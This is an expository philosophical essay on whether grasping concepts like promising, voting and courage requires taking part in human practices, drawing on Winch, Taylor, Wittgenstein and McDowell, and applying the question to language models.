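# Whether understanding human concepts requires taking part in human life, and whether machines can acquire that understanding

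## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Some philosophers hold that people can understand many human concepts only by taking part in the life those concepts belong to. The best-known modern statements of this view are in a 1958 book by the British philosopher Peter Winch and a 1971 essay by the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor. Both wrote about the understanding that social scientists need of the people they study. The same question now arises about whether computer programs that have learned from huge amounts of human writing can understand concepts such as promises, grief and courage, which they can talk about fluently.

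A man might be able to identify promises without error. He would know that "I'll be there at six", said to a friend who needs a lift, is a promise, that the same words from an actor on stage are not, and that "I'll probably be late" is only a prediction. But he might never have made, kept or broken a promise, or relied on anyone else's.

He may lack nothing, and know what a promise is without making any, much as a historian may know what a duel was without having fought one. He may lack a skill that the sorting has not tested, and so misjudge a case unlike any he has seen. He may have no idea why anyone would bother with promises, or how it feels when a friend who promised to come does not. Or he may know everything about promises but lack a position among other people, since nobody has ever held him to his word and he has never released anyone from theirs. Most of the disagreement about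 whether machines can understand such concepts is about which of these possibilities is right.

### Concepts, practices and forms of life

In this report, a concept is what lets someone treat different things as instances of one kind and draw the right conclusions about them. Someone with the concept of a promise can recognize promises, and also knows that a promise binds the speaker, that the hearer can waive it, and that breaking it calls for an excuse or an apology.

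A practice is an activity with standards for doing it correctly that its members teach, follow and enforce. In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, Taylor borrows an example from the philosopher John Searle to show that an activity can depend on such standards. Without the rule for the queen's move, and other rules like it, people could still push pieces of wood around a board, but they would not be playing chess. Taylor extends the point to activities that have no rulebook. Negotiators know which remarks break off the talks and which make a new offer, even though no statute lists them. Participation means acting within a practice as someone whose moves count, who can be corrected and can correct others.

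Practices depend on one another and on common human reactions. Promising would have little use among creatures that made no plans, never relied on each other and felt no resentment when let down. Ludwig Wittgenstein, the Austrian philosopher on whose later work Winch built, called this wider setting a "form of life", meaning the shared activities and reactions within which words have their use.

The case looks easiest to make for thick concepts, such as cruel or courageous, which describe and evaluate at once. Someone who calls an act cruel condemns it and also says a good deal about what happened, which the word "wrong" would leave open.

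### The lion and the strange country

Wittgenstein's most quoted remark on the subject is "If a lion could talk, we wouldn't be able to understand it," from the *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953. On its own, the sentence looks like a guess about lions' minds, and critics have answered it as one. They object that Wittgenstein knew nothing about animals and that a lion asking for meat would be easy enough to understand.

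The remarks around the lion sentence suggest a different reading. Just before it, Wittgenstein describes a traveller who comes to a country with entirely strange traditions and does not understand the people, despite having mastered their language. He adds that this is not because the traveller doesn't know what the people are saying to themselves. "We can't find our feet with them", he writes. The traveller follows every sentence but cannot tell how to respond to a gesture or a silence, or whether a remark was a joke.

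In these pages Wittgenstein argues against the idea that understanding someone means learning what goes on in a hidden inner space. In the same part of the book he says that if God had looked into our minds, he could not have seen there whom we were speaking of. The lion presents the same difficulty as the traveller's, but to a much greater degree. If the lion talks, it must have mastered ways of speaking, presumably among other lions who speak in the same ways, and the significance of what it said would depend on how those lions live. A transcript of its private thoughts would not help us understand it, because the transcript would be in the same language.

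The gap need not be permanent. Lions and people both look for food and shelter, protect their young and enjoy the sun, and with enough time they might develop some shared practices. The traveller, too, might come to understand the people by staying longer. Wittgenstein's two remarks show that mastering a language is different from understanding the people who speak it. He does not say here whether someone who has mastered the language could come to understand its speakers through more language alone.

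### What Winch and Taylor were arguing against

Winch taught at Swansea, where several of his colleagues were experts in Wittgenstein's philosophy. In *The Idea of a Social Science and Its Relation to Philosophy*, Winch (1958) attacked the assumption that the study of society should proceed like physics, by observing regularities from outside and generalising from them. One of his examples was a sociologist of religion. To study prayer, she has to identify which events are prayers by the worshippers' own standards. So she must relate to the worshippers not merely as an observer but more as a scientist relates to colleagues in the same laboratory, who share criteria for what counts as a result.

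Pettit (2000), in *Winch's double-edged idea of a social science*, calls this the participation thesis: to understand what people do, one must take part in their society, "at least in imagination". The investigator therefore need not live in that society. Taylor makes the same qualification when he says that an outsider can catch on to another civilisation's language of feeling only by getting into its way of life, "if only in imagination".

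Taylor aimed at a more specific target, the ideal of "brute data", by which he meant data that nobody can challenge by offering a different interpretation. Political scientists of the 1960s thought they had found such data in votes and in answers to questionnaires. They counted a raised hand at the right moment as a vote for the motion and a tick in a box as assent to a sentence, then looked for correlations between the two. One can object that writing a good questionnaire already requires understanding the people it is for. Defenders replied that it does not matter how a researcher finds a correlation, so long as it holds.

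Taylor's deeper objection was that this method cannot capture what makes a raised hand a vote. Voting requires a distinction between a real choice and a forced one, and the voters must draw that distinction in some form. A list of individual opinions will not contain it, because it is part of what makes up the shared practice and not merely a belief that many people hold. Taylor calls such a meaning intersubjective.

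He also considered the computer models of intelligence then entering psychology to be the most rigorous version of the same ideal, because they apply explicit procedures to input a machine can recognise and never rely on anyone's interpretation.

The claim about concepts goes beyond what either man set out to prove, since their subject was how one person understands what others do. The two are connected because people act under concepts. Someone who does not know what a promise is will see a man drive across town in the rain but will not recognize that he is keeping one.

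### Why language models are the test case

A language model is a program that developers train to predict text. They collect a vast body of writing, such as web pages, books, transcripts and computer code, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a network of adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, which start out random. For any stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty is about 0.69 if that probability was one in two, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The procedure shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model on sample answers, often written by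 people. They also have people or other programs score the model's own answers, and adjust the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose the text runs "She had given him her word, and when he found the house empty he". To predict well here, a model has to rate anger or worry as more likely than congratulation. The writing it learns from contains broken engagements, contract disputes, apologies, wedding vows and treatises on the ethics of promising. When the prediction stage ends, the model has trained on all this but has made no promise, and nobody has broken one to it. It is about as close as anyone has come to building the man who sorts promises. The later adjustment complicates the comparison a little, because scoring resembles the correction that a learner gets inside a practice, but the model does not correct the people who score it.

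Winch wrote in 1958 that understanding Chinese is not a matter of having "a firm grasp of the statistical probabilities" for Chinese words, since a man could have that grasp without knowing that he was dealing with a language at all. The remark counts less against such systems than it seems to, because a system that predicts well enough to converse in Chinese can answer questions, and a table of word frequencies cannot. Pettit, who quotes the passage with approval, says that the person who understands Chinese is the one who can speak it, and by that test there is at least a case that a fluent machine understands it. Taylor's complaint about computer models also applies only in part. The procedure is as mechanical as he feared, but the input consists of people's descriptions of their own conduct as promises, betrayals and excuses, rather than brute data.

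### Learning a concept and having it

The idea that understanding requires taking part mixes two claims. The learning claim is that one can acquire a concept only by taking part in the practice it belongs to. The constitution claim is that having the concept partly consists in taking part, however one acquired it.

Swimming and widowhood illustrate the difference between the learning claim and the constitution claim. People learn to swim by getting into the water, and perhaps there is no other way, but if a pill could give someone the skill overnight, she would be a swimmer. A pill could not make her a widow, because that takes a marriage and a death, not just a change in her. On the learning claim, understanding a concept such as promise is like being able to swim, and it can be acquired only by taking part in human life, whereas on the constitution claim it is a little like being a widow.

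Evidence bears differently on the two claims. According to the learning claim, taking part in human life is the only way to acquire the concept, so a single learner who acquired it another way would refute the claim. A machine that had never taken part but used the concept well, including in cases unlike anything in its training text, could be that learner. Defenders of the claim could still reply that the machine's performance was too narrow or too derivative to count as having the concept, but that is a dispute about evidence, which better tests could settle.

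How well a machine performs does not count for or against the constitution claim. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, makes a claim of this type about language models. On his account, undertaking a commitment consists in having a position in a practice where others can challenge what one says, impose sanctions and make one bear the consequences. The criterion is "not behavioral but positional", and he says he designed it so that no test result, however good, could meet it. He leaves open whether some future institution could give a machine such a position.

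A claim can be meaningful even if no test could refute it. For example, no test of a woman's abilities would show whether she is a widow. But such a claim has to be supported by argument alone, and Fenoglio's argument is about who can be committed to something. He treats whether models understand as a secondary question. Getting from his argument to the constitution claim about concepts requires a further premise, that understanding what a promise is includes being someone whom a promise can bind.

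That premise is open to doubt. In most legal systems a fifteen-year-old girl cannot fully bind herself by contract, yet she may know perfectly well what a contract is. But she has been giving and taking promises since she was small, so she is hardly an outsider. A clearer counterexample would be someone who takes no part in commitments of any kind and still talks sensibly about promises, but a human being like that is hard to find.

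Taylor gives an example that falls between the learning claim and the constitution claim. He says children in missionary schools take in the notions and values of a society that is not theirs, but only as abstract ideals, personal beliefs with no root in the way people around them live. In the original society, the same ideas belong to people's actual relations. Taylor thus grants that people can acquire ideas without the practice, which is a problem for a strict learning claim. But he holds that the ideas are then no longer quite the same, which is closer to the constitution claim. He offers no study of such children, and a mission school is itself a place where people act, teach and correct each other.

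### One person or a whole community

The claim also has two versions, which differ in who has to take part. On the community version, a concept exists only if some people take part, or once took part, in the related practice. The individual version requires everyone who has the concept to have taken part. A priest who has never married may understand marriage well enough to advise couples, though there would be nothing for him to understand if nobody had ever married. If so, marriage fits the community version but is a counterexample to the individual one.

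Winch's account of voting sets one condition on the voter's society and another on the voter. The society must have a parliament and a government that are related in a certain way, and the voter must have some familiarity with them. Familiarity requires much less than participation, and Winch was describing what it takes to vote, which is more than it takes to know what voting is. Taylor's intersubjective meanings support the community version of the claim, because he says they are rooted in social practice and so cannot belong to a single person. Wittgenstein's lion can also be used to distinguish the community version from the individual one, by asking whether a single lion raised among human talkers would be as hard to understand as a nation of lions. The sociologist Harry Collins has approached the remark this way.

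The difference between the two versions matters a great deal for machines. The community version does not rule out a language model's understanding of promises, because humans already make them. Only the individual version would rule that out, and an argument that some community must take part in a practice does not establish that everyone who understands it must.

Winch's main argument is that a standard of correctness needs other people to check one's use of it. This argument is less secure than he thought, even as support for the community version. Pettit objects that a solitary person could in principle notice that her reactions are more reliable in some circumstances than in others, and count her use of a word as correct when the circumstances are good. He accepts that other people provide the check for human beings, but takes this to be a contingent fact about our species. If he is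 right, anyone who wants to extend the requirement to a different kind of learner has to argue for it separately.

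## Shared action: how practices give words their meaning

In *The Idea of a Social Science*, Winch argues that the use of a single word implies the existence of a society. He starts with naming. Suppose a guide points at a peak and tells a visitor, "That's Everest." The gesture alone does not show whether the name belongs to the mountain, its summit or the snow on it, or what the visitor should call Everest tomorrow, when she sees it from another side. If she has learned the name, she will go on using it for the same mountain. Winch calls this following a rule, by which he means that there is a right and a wrong way for her to use the word, not that she consults an instruction.

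The visitor must also be able to misidentify Everest. Pettit, reconstructing the argument, explains that recognising the mountain again is an achievement only because she could fail at it. If whatever she chose to call Everest thereby became Everest, she would only be assigning names, and her words would convey nothing about the world.

### What a rule leaves open

It is harder to say what counts as using a word in the same way. Winch imagines a man who writes 1, 3, 5, 7 on a blackboard and asks an onlooker to continue the series. She offers 9, 11, 13, 15. He says she is wrong and writes a different continuation. She finds a rule that fits the longer series, but he rejects her next suggestion too. If this goes on long enough, she will conclude that he is not doing arithmetic. He may still be following the rule of writing anything except what she suggests. The numbers on the board fit that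 rule and many others, so they cannot determine which one he is following.

A formula such as "add two each time" does not settle how to go on, because people can apply it in more than one way. A second formula for applying the first would need a third, and so on. Winch connects this regress with a Lewis Carroll story in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but will not draw the conclusion until Achilles adds a premise stating that the conclusion follows. When Achilles adds it, the tortoise wants another premise stating that the conclusion follows from the enlarged set, and this continues without end. Anyone who reasons must at some point draw the conclusion without a further premise. Pettit calls the general lesson the practicality thesis: people cannot hold all their rules as formulae, and where they have no formula they go on in the way they have learned.

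So a formula cannot supply the standard of correctness. The visitor's own conviction cannot supply it either, because then whatever seemed right to her would be right. Winch says that other people supply it. They can tell her that she has misused the word, and she treats their reactions as a sign that she may have made a mistake. He does not require anyone to be present, only that somebody else could, in principle, discover which rule she is following. Pettit's objection about the solitary person who checks herself applies to this step.

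Winch also distinguishes following a rule from having a habit. The political philosopher Michael Oakeshott had described much of human conduct as habit, and Winch replied that habitual conduct can follow rules too. A person follows a rule if it makes sense to distinguish a right and a wrong way of doing the thing, even if the person cannot state the rule. Winch contrasts a human learner with a dog trained to balance a lump of sugar on its nose until its owner gives a command. If the dog eats the sugar early, we may call this a mistake, but the standard is the owner's. The dog has acquired a response without grasping, as the human learner does, what counts as doing the same thing again.

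Winch concludes that having concepts requires social relations with people who can correct one another, and that many of those relations are partly made up of concepts. Thunder existed before anybody had a concept of it, but nobody could have given or obeyed commands before people had some concept of a command. A soldier who turns left when his sergeant shouts is obeying only if he takes the shout as an order.

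### Votes, bookmarks and economists

Winch's main example of meaningful action is a man who votes Labour at a general election. The man may have no reason to give, perhaps because he votes as his father did and has never thought about it. His act still has a definite sense, and Winch asks what makes it a vote and not a move in a game or part of a religious rite. He answers that, given the right institutions, it is a vote because the man is aware of the "symbolic relation" between marking the paper now and the government that takes office afterwards.

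Winch then imagines foreign rulers who introduce elections among people to whom the idea is alien. Officials persuade these people to mark slips of paper and drop them into boxes. In Winch's view, they are not voting if they have no idea of the significance of what they are doing, even if the officials count the slips and install the winner.

Someone who leaves a slip of paper between two pages of a book is using it as a bookmark only if she means it to settle where she will start reading again. Her action commits her to doing something later, much as defining a word commits a speaker to using it in a certain way. Winch thinks meaningful behaviour involves rules because nobody could be committed to anything if there were no difference between keeping to what one had done earlier and departing from it.

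Winch allows social scientists to use terms that the people they study do not use. Economists, for example, speak of "liquidity preference", meaning people's preference for holding wealth as cash, which they can spend at once, over assets such as bonds. A shopkeeper may never have heard the term, but an economist who uses it must understand money, profit, cost and risk, which are concepts that shopkeepers use in running their shops. Without that connection, the term would not describe economic activity.

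He makes the same point about psychoanalysis. An analyst may explain a patient's neurosis in terms the patient cannot follow. But an analyst who went to the Trobriand Islands in the Pacific could not apply Freud's ideas about fathers and sons without first finding out what a father is to the islanders.

In these examples, understanding a concept requires less action than one might expect. Winch's economist has to understand profit and risk, but she does not have to run a shop. She has presumably spent money and taken risks herself. Perhaps she needed that experience to understand the concepts, but Winch's example does not show that she did.

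### Bargaining and the consensus village

Taylor reaches a similar conclusion about concepts and social relations by looking at the language of negotiation. In societies like his own, people can enter into negotiations, make a new offer, break off talks, and bargain in good or bad faith. Someone who bargains in bad faith negotiates without intending to reach agreement. These distinctions presuppose a picture of the people involved as separate parties with their own aims who choose to deal with each other.

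Taylor's contrasting case is the traditional Japanese village, for which he relies on the historian Thomas C. Smith. The villagers highly valued unanimous decisions, and they discussed and adjusted their differences. But if two parties had formed, each trying to outvote the other or push it into the best available settlement, the villagers would have considered the consensus shattered. Taylor admits that his picture of the village is simplified, but this hardly weakens his argument, which depends only on the possibility of a society where people settle their differences without bargaining.

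Taylor thinks the villagers lack the practice of negotiating, not just the vocabulary for it. He contrasts negotiation with astronomy. People who have never heard of Newton's mechanics live under the same sky as those who have, but understand it differently. The villagers, however, have no bargaining to understand differently. A man who walks out of a village meeting may be ill or insulting his neighbours, but he cannot be breaking off negotiations.

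Bargaining and its vocabulary depend on each other. Words such as "offer" and "bad faith" would have no sensible use where nobody bargained, and nobody could bargain without drawing these distinctions in some form, even if they had no explicit words for them. Taylor points out that people can mark the difference between public and private business by switching to another dialect or a more formal style, even if their language has no terms for "public" and "private".

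He contrasts such distinctions with rules that only regulate something people could do anyway. For example, chess players say "j'adoube" when they touch a piece without intending to play it, but people could still play chess without that rule.

Finer distinctions depend on practices too. A subordinate's manner can strike his superior as respectful, cringing, mildly mocking or insolent. According to Taylor, each description gets its meaning by contrast with the others, as "red" does by contrast with other colour words, and the whole range of descriptions is available only in a society where some people have the power to command others.

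### Why adding up beliefs is not enough

The political scientists whom Taylor criticised would describe the difference between the village and a bargaining society by listing what individuals believe and value. Suppose they survey the villagers about compromise and majority decisions after a winter in which every villager has privately come to think that bargaining would be a good idea. The survey might give the same results as one in a commercial city, but the village would still have no negotiations. Nothing a villager said would yet count as an offer, and his neighbours would not know how to turn one down without breaking with him.

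According to Taylor, negotiators bring their own goals, opinions and resentments to a meeting. The norms that make it a negotiation don't come from them individually, because those norms must already be the common property of their society before anyone can negotiate. He therefore calls such meanings intersubjective.

Someone who wants to explain society through individuals can give a better reply than the survey by including people's beliefs about each other's beliefs. When a seller says "forty", he expects the buyer to take this as the price at which he will sell, the buyer knows he expects this, and each would resent the other for backing out after a handshake. With enough of these interlocking attitudes, the result looks much like negotiation, although each attitude belongs to an individual. A defender of Taylor could answer that the idea of a price at which someone will sell already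 involves the practice. But perhaps it involves only a prediction about what the seller will do and a readiness to resent him if he doesn't.

Taylor's example does not rule this version out. Winch argued similarly against explaining society through individuals, but Pettit thinks he did not establish that conclusion. Whichever side is right, the concept of negotiation depends on shared action, because interlocking expectations also need at least two people who deal with each other.

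### Sharing a practice without agreeing

Intersubjective meaning does not require agreement, so someone can understand a practice from within while despising it. Taylor says shared meaning can even make conflict worse. The Reformation and the American Civil War, he says, were so fierce because both sides fully understood each other. When he published his essay in 1971, many young people were attacking the idea of a society based on negotiation. He thought their rejection was bitter because bargaining was part of a life they found hard to avoid. Their alternatives still seemed abstract because nobody yet lived by them.

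Taylor distinguishes intersubjective meanings from common meanings. Almost everyone in a society may respond to the same type of beauty without anyone knowing it except advertisers' market researchers. That shared response is not a common meaning. In Quebec, by contrast, the survival of a French-speaking nation is an aspiration that people know they share, and they refer to it in public debate. Intersubjective meanings give people a language for talking about their social life, while common meanings give them shared purposes and celebrations within it. He thinks common meanings are what make a community.

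Common meanings do not require agreement either. Americans appeal to freedom as a common ideal but understand it differently, and Taylor thinks the most bitter fights in a society start from such differences. He also thinks that a strong set of common meanings needs a strong web of intersubjective ones. In his view, when common meanings fade, groups grow apart and begin to describe social life in different languages.

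The distinction limits what an argument from shared action can show that a newcomer needs. To understand what an offer is, she needs some grasp of bargaining, but she does not need to share the loyalties of the people she bargains with. For example, two strangers can haggle over a used car even if they agree on nothing else.

### Whether all meaningful behaviour follows rules

In 1958 Winch claimed that all meaningful behaviour is governed by rules. Critics replied that this claim is too broad. There is a wrong way to castle in chess or fill in a ballot paper, but it is hard to say what would count as going for an evening stroll wrongly. Winch had considered a similar case, an anarchist who refuses to live by fixed norms, and argued that even the anarchist has reasons for what he does and makes a point of living as he does. That may be true, but it stretches "rule" to cover almost anything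 people do for a reason.

In the preface to the 1990 edition, Winch weakened his claim that past experience is relevant to what people do now only because their actions exemplify rules. He allowed that the behaviour might instead be "in relevant respects, analogous to behaviour which exemplifies rules". Pettit considers the change minor and slightly misguided. He argues that the new distinction would make better sense if following a rule always meant grasping a formula, but Winch's own regress argument had denied that.

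Pettit's defence works for habits with an unstated standard, such as how close to stand to a stranger. It does not answer the critics' example of strolling, because a word can have a standard of correctness even if the activity it describes has none. Someone who calls a sprint a stroll has made a mistake, but there need not be a correct way to stroll. With promises, both the word and the activity have standards, because a promise exists only where people hold speakers to what they have said. Winch's argument therefore ties votes, promises and offers closely to practices, but strolls and toothaches more loosely, since people would still walk about and have bad teeth without shared standards. The objection has less force against Taylor, because the practices he describes need no clearly defined rules.

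### Who has to act

For concepts such as vote and offer, Winch and Taylor make a good case for the community version of the claim, but the individual version needs further support.

Clot-Goudard (2024), in *Understanding Others, Conceptual Know-How and Social World*, argues that understanding other people is a kind of know-how gained by joining in shared activities, rather than a matter of finding out what is in their heads. A fairly young child who walks into a room can report that a woman is sitting and writing, but the child needs the concept of writing to do so. Clot-Goudard follows Wittgenstein in treating a concept as a technique for using a word. He argues that learning this technique involves handling pencil and paper, imitating the shapes of letters, and forming and reading words. He draws on Elizabeth Anscombe, Wittgenstein's student and translator, who found it plausible that "we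 would have no concept of length apart from some activity of measuring".

Anscombe's "we" could refer to the community or to each of its members. A people who never measured anything would plausibly have no concept of length as an exact quantity. This does not imply that each person who has the concept must have measured something, although nearly everyone has.

Writing makes a better test, because many people have lived among writers without learning to write. An illiterate man who dictates a letter to a scribe knows what the scribe is doing and why, and he knows that he has grounds for complaint if the letter contains something he did not say. Yet he has never written a word himself. Clot-Goudard could answer that the man does take part, since he sends letters and perhaps receives them. That is fair, but taking part then means having some role in the dealings that surround an activity,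 rather than carrying it out.

Winch's argument allows the same distinction. It requires other people who can correct how someone uses the word "promise". They could do this for a person who has never made a promise, just as a law teacher corrects students who have never had a mortgage. Talking about promises is a different practice from making them, and Harry Collins has built a theory of expertise on this kind of difference. The difficulty also remains for the regress argument, which establishes that definitions are never enough because people must know how to go on where the definitions stop. They might learn this by judging many examples and having others correct them, without making promises themselves.

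Taylor asks more of individuals. He says that terms such as "autonomy" are opaque to people in societies without the practice of negotiation. His own essay is evidence against a strong version of this claim. Relying on a historian's book, he explains the consensus village to readers who have never lived in one, and they can see why the villagers would dread a split into two parties. Their understanding would be thin, since they might still have no idea how to behave at a village meeting. But if description can provide even a thin understanding, people can begin to understand a practice without taking part in it, and Taylor would have to show what description can never add.

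Winch thought that understanding a practice took more than learning its rules. Lagerspetz and Ahlskog, in *Sixty-Five Years of an Idea*, stress that for him language games (activities in which people use words) have meaning only because they connect with a wider context of human life, which also matters for his later work on witchcraft among the Azande of central Africa. Understanding the point of a language game means seeing those connections. A student who could define every term in a wage negotiation but knew nothing about rent, pride or hunger would not see why anyone took part. This is a considerably higher standard than knowing the rules, but it still concerns what the student can see.

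A better argument for individual participation comes from the dog with the sugar. The dog's behaviour meets a standard, but the standard is its owner's. One could say the same of a learner who only ever adjusted to correction. But a pupil who answers her teacher, "No, he only said he'd probably come, so he didn't promise," is applying the standard herself, and can use it to correct the person who taught it to her. This is a reason to think that anyone who has a concept must be able to give corrections as well as take them. However, the pupil could correct her teacher about whether someone promised without ever having made a promise herself. The argument therefore requires her to take part in some practice of judging and correcting, but not in every practice she has a concept of. For a language model, the corresponding question is whether it applies a standard, as the pupil does, or only meets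 one, as the dog does.

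## Shared values: why evaluative words may need an insider's view of their point

Whether someone made a promise depends on what they said and meant, but deciding whether an act was courageous also requires judging whether there was anything in it to admire. Taylor thought that nobody can use a word like "courageous" well without seeing what is good about courage. If he was right, a learner could know all the customs surrounding the word and still misapply it in the first unfamiliar case, because she could not see why anyone cared about courage.

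### Strong evaluation

Taylor's account of values begins with how people judge their own desires. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt had observed that people want to have some desires and not to have others. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, gives the example of someone eating an ice cream on a beach when a child starts to drown. She wants both to finish the ice cream and to save the child, but she also cares which of these desires she acts on.

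Someone hesitating between vanilla and strawberry picks whichever she feels like, and neither flavour is beneath her. Taylor calls this weak evaluation. In strong evaluation, people rank their desires by worth, as noble or base, profound or superficial. They rank motives, emotions, characters and whole ways of life the same way, and they think the standard applies regardless of what they want.

The difference between weak and strong evaluation shows when someone's feelings change. If a person who likes vanilla comes to prefer strawberry, her earlier preference gives her no reason to choose vanilla. But if she stopped caring about drowning children, she could not put it down to a change of taste. Taylor says that people who lost such concerns would be "shown up as insensitive or brutish or morally perverse".

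As Meijer explains, Taylor thinks strong evaluation is essential to being a full human agent, not just a habit most humans have. He uses this claim to argue against naturalism, the view that natural science can ultimately explain human conduct in its own terms. One of his targets is the classical utilitarian, who claims to count pleasures and pains without ranking some desires as nobler than others. Taylor replies that the utilitarian thinks people ought to care about everyone's happiness, and so does rank desires.

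Critics object that the way moral demands feel proves nothing about what anyone ought to do. Taylor answers that the objection holds for tastes in ice cream, since wanting vanilla is no reason to think one ought to want it. He thinks it fails for strongly valued ends, because people cannot disown these ends and still see their own lives clearly. That may be true of human beings, but Taylor needs a claim about language to settle whether someone who ranked nothing as noble or base could still learn how other people use those words.

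### How a word reaches a new case

Taylor uses the term "desirability characterisation" for words that people use to say what makes something worth wanting or admiring. Suppose a woman admires sophisticated people, and a newcomer tries to work out whom she means. He notices that they know about wine, dress quietly and speak several languages. They then meet a man who fits all three descriptions but brings up his languages at every dinner. The newcomer would count him as sophisticated, but the woman finds him rather vulgar, because she admires people who are at ease without needing to impress anyone.

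On Taylor's view, the newcomer cannot tell how the word applies to this man until he sees the good that she sees in sophistication. Even with "does not show off" added, his list would still mislead him if another guest mentioned speaking several languages because someone at the table needed an interpreter.

Taylor wrote in 1971 that someone who defends one interpretation can only appeal to other interpretations, and finally to "a common understanding of the expressions". More evidence may not convince a person who lacks that understanding, and Taylor thought the right advice might be "change yourself".

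Taylor also wanted more than accurate use. NAU's *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Papers 2*, a set of university teaching notes, quotes his view that a theory which only predicts what people do is insufficient, because it "must also make sense of the agents". A newcomer who predicted all the woman's verdicts might still find her admiration baffling, and Taylor would say that the newcomer did not yet understand her. A good enough predictor would refute the claim that only people who see the good can apply the word to new cases, but it would not show that prediction is enough for understanding.

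### McDowell and the missing pattern

Many philosophers have hoped to split thick concepts into a description and an evaluation. According to *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument*, Charles Stevenson and Richard Hare thought that someone who calls an act courageous says that it has certain purely descriptive features, A, B and C, and expresses approval of it because of them. Both were non-cognitivists, who hold that moral judgements express attitudes and do not state facts. If the split works, an outsider could use the word accurately by learning A, B and C, without sharing the approval.

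The philosopher John McDowell attacked this idea in his 1981 paper *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following*. Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, identifies its target as the assumption that thick concepts have a "descriptive shape" which people can master without evaluating anything. McDowell asked why anyone should expect such a shape to exist. People call it courageous to run into a burning house, to tell a friend an unwelcome truth, to refuse to fight, and sometimes to stop a treatment that might prolong one's life. If we describe these acts without evaluating them, everything they have in common may also be shared by many acts that nobody admires. Philosophers call this claim the shapelessness thesis.

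The argument draws on the same passages of Wittgenstein as Winch's blackboard example. No formula determines how it should be applied, and McDowell thought that speakers keep using a word in the same way because they share a sense of what matters, rather than because some feature common to all its uses guides them. He accepted that two acts cannot differ in courage unless they also differ in some other respect. One could therefore list every past courageous act in purely physical terms, but the list would not help anyone judge whether a new act was courageous.

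McDowell said that to follow a community's use of a word, an outsider must at least try to make sense of the community's admiration, as Bernard Williams's sympathetic observer does, but he did not say that she must share it. In this sense, a person can take an insider's view without having an insider's loyalties.

McDowell's case rests on examples and on an explanation of why philosophers expect a pattern, so it makes shapelessness plausible without proving it. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that those who think thick concepts cannot be split must accept shapelessness for evaluative concepts in general, along with radical holism and particularism. Holism is the view that a feature which counts in favour of one act may count against another. Particularism, in the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* calls the strongest defensible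 one, is the view that moral thought does not need a supply of moral principles to be rational. Someone could find McDowell convincing about courage but hesitate to accept these broader claims.

### The reply from learning

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, replied that a word would be impossible to learn if the things it applied to shared no descriptive pattern. Children hear a limited number of acts called right, cruel or courageous, then apply the words to acts nobody has discussed with them and mostly agree with other speakers. This success would be a mystery if the acts each word describes had nothing in common at the descriptive level.

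They also describe a series of judgements about one act. Someone learns that the act broke a promise and thinks it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and decides it was right. Later she learns that many more people died as a result, and returns to her original verdict. Her judgement changes each time because she has new descriptive information. The example somewhat favours their argument, though, because a short rule fits all three verdicts: breaking a promise is wrong unless it saves more lives than are lost as a result. No such obvious rule fits McDowell's examples.

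Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, examines a further argument by Jackson, Pettit and Smith against shapelessness. They start from the platitude that a word applies to things because of how they are, and conclude that those things ought to have something in common. Tsu doesn't find this argument compelling and considers shapelessness a live option. A defender of shapelessness can say that each courageous act is courageous because of how it is, without agreeing that the same features are responsible every time.

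The argument from learning is harder to answer, but it shows less than it seems to. A child comes to her lessons with reactions such as fear of pain, attachment to particular people and admiration for her older brother. Examples that are enough to teach her might not be enough for a creature without these reactions. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could answer that the child's brain takes in sights and sounds and produces verdicts, so there must be some function from those inputs to the verdicts. They would surely be right, but the function may depend on her fears and attachments, and it may be impossible to describe without describing a large part of human psychology. So a pattern very probably exists, and the disagreement is about who could find it and from how many examples.

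### A hundred uses of "courageous"

Imagine an outsider visiting a village who records 100 occasions on which the villagers either called an act courageous or refused to. She knows what happened each time but has no idea why they admire what they admire. She tries two rules. Under the danger rule, an act is courageous if the person knowingly risks bodily injury. Under the loss rule, an act is courageous if the person knowingly risks losing anything they greatly value, including life and limb. Each rule matches the villagers' verdicts on 95 of the 100 occasions.

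The rules differ only about people who risk a serious loss other than injury, and her record contains ten of them. The villagers applied the word "courageous" to the five clerks who contradicted a powerful employer, but not to the five gamblers who staked their farms. The danger rule therefore wrongly excludes the clerks, and the loss rule wrongly includes the gamblers.

Then an accountant reports her firm's fraud, knowing she will never work in her profession again. She is courageous on the loss rule but not on the danger rule. The scores of 95 do not help the outsider decide, because the rules gave the same answer on 90 occasions and each was right on half of the ten where they differed.

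This holds beyond the example. If two rules each miss five cases and share k of those misses, they disagree on 10 − 2k cases, and each is right on half of those. If they miss the same five, k is 5 and they agree on every case in the record.

The outsider could use more data to choose between the danger rule and the loss rule. Suppose he finds twenty more people who reported wrongdoing at work, and the villagers call eighteen of them courageous. The loss rule matches eighteen of the twenty verdicts, and the danger rule matches only two.

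But she should already suspect that both rules are wrong. If the loss rule were correct and the villagers strayed from it at random one time in twenty, the chance that they would stray on five or more of those ten occasions would be less than one in 10,000. The cases the loss rule misses are not random, since they all involve gamblers. The same calculation counts against the danger rule, which misses all the clerks.

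So she tries a third rule: people act courageously if they knowingly risk a serious loss to benefit others. Suppose this rule fits all 100 cases and also counts the accountant as courageous. Then an official resigns rather than swear a false oath, and the villagers admire her courage even though her resignation helps nobody. The outsider can extend the rule to cover honesty, but she may then meet a case that involves loyalty. More data eliminates particular rules but never leaves exactly one, as with the numbers on Winch's blackboard.

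That is equally true of "green", so it does not show that evaluative words are special. People learn "green" from a few examples because their eyes work alike and they find it natural to extend the word in the same way. If McDowell is right, they learn "courageous" similarly, but rely on a shared sense of what is worth a sacrifice instead of colour vision. A colour-blind person can sort green things with an instrument that measures light, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith could point out, but an instrument for courage would have to detect what people consider worth a sacrifice.

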